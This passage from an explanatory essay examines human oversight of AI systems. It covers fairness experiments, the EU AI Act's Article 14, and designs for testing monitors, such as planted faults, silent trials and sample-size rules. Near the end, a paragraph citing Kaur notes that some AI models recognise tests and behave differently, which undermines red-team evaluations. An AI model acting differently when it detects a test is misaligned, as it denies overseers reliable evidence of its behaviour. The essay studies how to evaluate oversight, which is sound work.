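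A right to human review after the event has its own problems. People have to know they can ask for it, and many cannot afford to pursue a case. The harm may continue while they wait. The reviewer may also be no better at judging the algorithm than anyone else.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because people who contest a decision usually supply new information. A patient may report, for example, that the hospital filed someone else's heart recording under their name. Most of the studies Green cites tested whether people could improve on an algorithm's prediction, not whether they could check its facts. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The right to contest a decision is therefore still valuable, but the people affected need free help to use it, and reviewers need to be able to investigate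 the facts.

### Legitimacy and public opinion

Green's evidence counts against relying on people to check each decision, but he doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms. He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing. If the agency intended people to oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could do so. The public would then have to review and approve the plan, and some algorithms would not be approved.

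Salgado-Criado points to a distinction in democratic theory between input legitimacy, which comes from having the right people decide, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. A more accurate AI system has a claim to output legitimacy. An elected body can add input legitimacy by approving the system's purpose and thresholds, but a junior employee who clicks "approve" adds very little.

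The public seems to find a human reviewer reassuring. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. They considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised it. This review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

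This is good evidence about what looks fair, but the experiments did not measure whether human review made the decisions fairer. Chen and colleagues warn that organisations could use nominal review to make a flawed algorithm acceptable. Johann Laux similarly said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that people trust AI more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

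The results suggest that many people want a human to have the final say in court but may accept a version of this that does nothing for them, so the results should not settle who decides.

### Whether overseers make outcomes fairer

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory software (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then used the results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both.

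Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some chose without help, and others had advice from one of the two versions. The professionals earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender bias in choices | Nationality bias in choices |
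|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair version | None found | Favoured Germans |
| Generic version | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory software as readily as the fair version, despite the warning. They followed neither closely, choosing an applicant the software rated clearly higher only about 55% of the time. So their choices were probably less biased than the discriminatory software's would have been, but the professionals still discriminated. They also overrode the fair version partly to suit their own preferences.

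Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the software, which supports the critics' claim that people override good advice. However, the generic version was more accurate (91 to 92%) than the fair version (84.5%). An employer who let the more accurate version decide would therefore have chosen the one that discriminated, so accuracy is not enough to determine who or what should decide.

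In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An overseer inside a company may therefore be reluctant to challenge a system that serves the company well, even when they can see it is unfair. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

Goulas and colleagues tested a simpler kind of fairness with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, which was always wrong by three points. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark.

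| Correct mark | Who supposedly gave the 5 | Average error after the teacher's review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A colleague | 1.38 points |
| 8 | An AI system | 1.58 points |
| 2 | A colleague | 1.93 points |
| 2 | An AI system | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less fully when they thought it came from AI. The difference was 0.2 points, or 14%, before adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and 0.3 points, or 22%, after. When the mark was too high, believing it came from AI made no significant difference. A student marked too harshly by AI may therefore get less help from a human reviewer than one marked too harshly by a teacher.

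The errors that remained in every group matter more than the effect of the label. Without review, each mark would have been wrong by three points. The teachers reduced the average error by 36% to 54%, but they had the correct answers in front of them and should have been able to remove nearly all of it.

Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, and no student's real grade was at stake. Teachers might take more care over their own students. But they would rarely have a list of correct answers for an essay, and they might have dozens to check.

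Both experiments suggest that employers should monitor the overseers as well as the software. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking overrides for bias. Employers can do this by recording each override and comparing how often overseers reject the software's advice for different groups. Some agencies already require written reasons for overrides and a supervisor's approval. Green considers these requirements worth testing, but the supervisor might share the overseer's bias.

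### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. Article 14 says that providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

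- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. That should reduce false matches, but only if the second person doesn't copy the first.

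The list gives overseers power and knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory that also requires self-control and the intention to do the job properly. A tired or bored overseer may fail on either, and it is much harder for a law to keep overseers interested than to require a stop button. In the study's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that AI had graded, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found it ineffective and frustrating.

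Article 14 also leaves the main value judgements open. As Salgado-Criado notes, the Act sets no figures for acceptable fairness, so organisations that use AI will have considerable freedom to choose their own. A bank could meet the requirement for human oversight without giving its customers any say in how many good borrowers it may reject.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Laux attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards for how companies should carry out oversight.

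Standards may also encourage companies to treat oversight as a checklist. Laux imagines an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then records that the overseer has received proper instruction. The employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy in this way before anyone relies on it, but concedes this would be slow and expensive.

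## Tests that could settle the empirical question

The kind of evaluation Laux wants for oversight policies could also settle much of the dispute over detection. Most studies have compared only two arrangements, including the heart study and MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. Neither study tested monitoring by people who collect their own data, which is what defenders of human monitoring most need to test.

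### A study with four groups

Suppose several water companies test monitors at 2,000 pumping stations, where AI analyses vibration, pressure and temperature readings. They assign the stations at random to four groups:

| Group | What the people use |
|---|---|
| AI alone | No people monitor |
| People alone | The sensor readings |
| AI and people with the same data | The sensor readings |
| AI and people with separate data | Site visits, handheld instruments and customers' phone calls |

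The same repair crews answer alarms in every group, and they act if either the AI or a person raises one. The two mixed groups get equal staff time, so any advantage of separate data can't come from extra staff. People record their own verdict before they see the AI's, so the researchers can calculate the correlation between human and AI errors. The study should last at least a year, because two-hour laboratory sessions can't show how months of quiet affect attention.

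Comparing the two mixed groups would show whether separate information matters, but not whether a person has to collect it. To test that, the companies would need a fifth group, in which a second program from an unrelated developer has its own sensors.

The study should count floods, injuries and hours without water, as well as detections. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A monitor that detects more faults may not prevent more harm if the extra faults are trivial or the crew arrives too late. Shutdowns caused by false alarms should count as harm too.

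Researchers rarely measure this. According to a study reported by HealthDay (2026), researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices it examined, all authorised by the American regulator.

The companies also have to decide in advance what "no worse" means. Otherwise they could declare the AI safe on its own because a study too small to reliably detect a difference found no significant one. Suppose they accept up to 20% more harm from AI alone than from AI with people, the margin MASAI used. If the two are equally good, the study needs about 470 harmful failures in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. With one harmful failure per station every two years, 500 stations in each group would take nearly two years to produce that many. A single company with 50 stations in each group would need about 19 years.

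### Planted faults

Researchers can get results sooner by planting faults. Because they know where every planted fault is, they can also count the ones that both the AI and the people miss, which was not possible in the heart study.

Many airports already test their baggage screeners this way. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored higher on planted images also did better in the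 covert tests.

However, screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images. The scores are therefore useful for ranking screeners, but they overstate the share of real threats a screener would catch.

Some planted images are easier to spot because they look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the planted threats. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items. The researchers estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate on planted images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the flaw probably explains little of the gap that Buser and colleagues found.

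Planting faults also makes them more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Airports plant threats in bag images partly for this reason. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of the bag images contained a planted threat, far more than the share of bags that contain real bombs. A study that plants faults should therefore plant them at the same rate in every group, and its results apply only to services that keep planting them.

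The airport records also lack a usable count of false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would get a perfect score.

A test that compares people with AI could also mislead because the software might detect traces of editing that no person can see, and so score well on planted images without being good at finding bombs. The water companies could avoid this problem by including some physical faults, such as a slightly loosened fitting, among the false readings.

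Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving overseers a break or more training when they miss an error planted in an AI agent's work. A developer might test an agent in a similar way, by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use tests of overseers for surveillance, and that people may start to focus on scoring well. For example, an overseer who is paid to find planted errors may get good at recognising which errors are planted.

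### Running a monitor silently

An organisation can test a new monitor by running it on live data beside the current one, without acting on the new monitor's alarms. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, did this with AI that reads clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On past notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover judgements about severity, cause and certainty, so the drop doesn't measure detection alone, but it is still large enough to make a test on old records a poor basis for removing human monitors.

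Gallifant and colleagues then had 17 research staff review 20 notes, some with the AI's help and some without. The help cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four and made completely correct answers more likely. Staff agreement on the severity of current side effects also rose, from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the accuracy of their severity grades did not clearly improve. This could happen if reviewers copied the AI's mistakes along with its correct answers, in which case several people checking the same AI would catch few more mistakes than one person would.

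Silent running can't show how much harm a monitor prevents, because nobody acts on its alarms. It also can't fully test the AI when the current monitor acts first. If a technician fixes a pump after hearing a strange noise, nobody learns whether the silent AI would have raised an alarm an hour later. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals have no clear guidelines for silent trials, and that the methods and measures vary enormously.

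The most useful result of a silent trial for this dispute would be a list of cases in which only the AI or only a person raised an alarm. Investigators could examine all of these, along with a random sample of cases in which neither did.

### New sites and changed conditions

A monitor that works well at one site may do worse at another, or at the same site a year later. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that medical AI can deteriorate as patients, scanners and working practices change. It also found that experts widely recommend watching for this but have not settled how often to check or what result should prompt action.

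*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a partial remedy, sorting test cases by operating conditions and weighting the results by how common each condition is in real use. Suppose an AI monitor misses 1% of pump faults in warm weather and 10% in freezing weather. A test with equal numbers of warm-weather and freezing-weather faults gives a miss rate of 5.5%. For a station where 90% of faults occur in freezing weather, the weighted rate is 9.1%.

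Tests of an AI monitor cover only the conditions that someone has thought to include. Human monitors also need to be tested under different conditions, since a technician who knows the sounds of one station may be much less useful at another.

### Disabling the monitor

Wimbledon accidentally tested what happens when a monitor stops working. The water companies could do this deliberately by disabling the AI at random times while a hidden backup continues monitoring, and recording how long it takes anyone to notice. Gaube and colleagues call taking over from a failed system "handover" and treat it as the least demanding way for oversight to be effective.

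The result will depend on how the monitor fails. If it goes silent, a simple program that checks for a signal every minute should detect the failure sooner than any person. If its readings have frozen at normal values, that program will miss the failure, but someone standing beside the pump might notice it. The study should include both kinds of failure, because testing only one would favour either the program or the person.

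### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches every fault in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

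| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, with none missed | Cases to watch if one in 1,000 has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |

A single miss raises the number of faults in the bottom row from 30,000 to about 47,000. A monitor that misses only 1 fault in 100,000 still has about a 26% chance of failing the test by missing at least one of the 30,000.

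By the same rule, if the AI misses 20 of 1,000 planted faults and people catch none of those 20, people might still be able to catch up to 14% of the AI's misses overall. To lower that limit to 1%, the study needs about 300 AI misses, which takes 15,000 planted faults if the AI misses 2% of them.

All these figures assume that the faults are independent. Freezing the same sensor 30,000 times tests very little. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a system may pass a long run of tests for reasons other than being reliable. A few early failures followed by a long run of successes can even strengthen the case for reliability, because the failures show that the tests were not all effectively the same.

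Testing AI models poses a special problem because some can recognise a test and behave differently. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that thousands of trials of such a model may reveal little more than how it behaves when it recognises a test.

Kaur also shows that a well-chosen test can provide more evidence than a large one. Suppose an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. Suppose also that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary prompt in 1,000, and a safe one to one in 2,000. Passing the test once is then as good evidence of safety as giving no harmful answers to about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The water companies would similarly learn more from faults that distinguish good monitors from bad ones than from thousands of faults that every monitor catches.

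### Failures too rare or harmful to test

Catastrophic failures are too rare for this kind of testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

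Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because the remaining faults rarely caused failures. Any fix may also introduce a new fault.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses self-driving cars as its example, recommends combining test results with evidence from a system's design and verification. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that this helps but thought it was not enough for the most extreme requirements.

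Near misses are common enough to count, but they are informative about catastrophes only if the two have similar causes. Kaur borrows a rule from medicine, where a substitute measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. The water companies could check whether stations with more near misses go on to have more floods. They can't do this for a disaster that has never happened. The records also include only the near misses that someone or something noticed, so they provide little evidence about failures that every monitor missed.

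Simulated faults let researchers repeat a rare failure as often as they like and see whether people have the information and authority to stop it. But researchers can't simulate a failure that nobody has imagined, and people may act differently when nobody can get hurt. The airport results suggest that simulated faults are better for comparing human monitors with one another than for estimating how many real failures they would miss.

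### Results that should change minds

Both sides should agree on the following before the study begins:

| Result | What should follow |
|---|---|
| People with separate data catch none of 300 varied problems that the AI missed | Defenders should stop claiming that people are needed to detect failures of the kinds tested |
| AI alone allows no more harm than AI with people, within the agreed margin, including at new sites | Companies have no safety reason to keep people watching for such failures |
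| People with separate data catch a distinct class of failures that the AI misses, and harm falls | Critics should accept that a less accurate monitor can improve on a better one |
| People with the same data add nothing, but people with separate data do | Companies should move people from the dashboard to work that gives them their own information |
| A second program with its own sensors does as well as the people with separate data | Defenders are right about external monitors but wrong that these have to be human |

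One distinct class of faults might be pumps that run normally but send water to the wrong place. If people caught only scattered faults that the AI missed, that would be weaker evidence for human monitoring, unless the AI still missed those faults when its threshold was lowered until it alone raised as many false alarms as the AI and the people had together.

Even if a study showed that people clearly detect failures better than the AI, their advantage might not last. Once people have found a class of failures, engineers can often add a sensor or retrain the AI to catch it. The case for human monitoring is strongest if people keep finding new classes after each such improvement. Testing this would require repeating the study whenever the AI changed substantially.

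### Premises that would survive any result

The study could test whether monitors that detect faults well also choose good responses, but it could not settle the critics' premise that the better detector should decide.

The test results would also not refute the defenders' premises about accountability, the right to contest a decision and legitimate power. Even if AI alone prevented the most harm, a customer whose home flooded would still need someone to answer for it. People with separate data would not gain the right to decide which neighbourhood loses its water during a repair just because they prevented more harm.

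The study would rest on value judgements, such as whether 20% more harm is tolerable in exchange for lower bills. People at risk of flooding have a strong claim to a say in those judgements.
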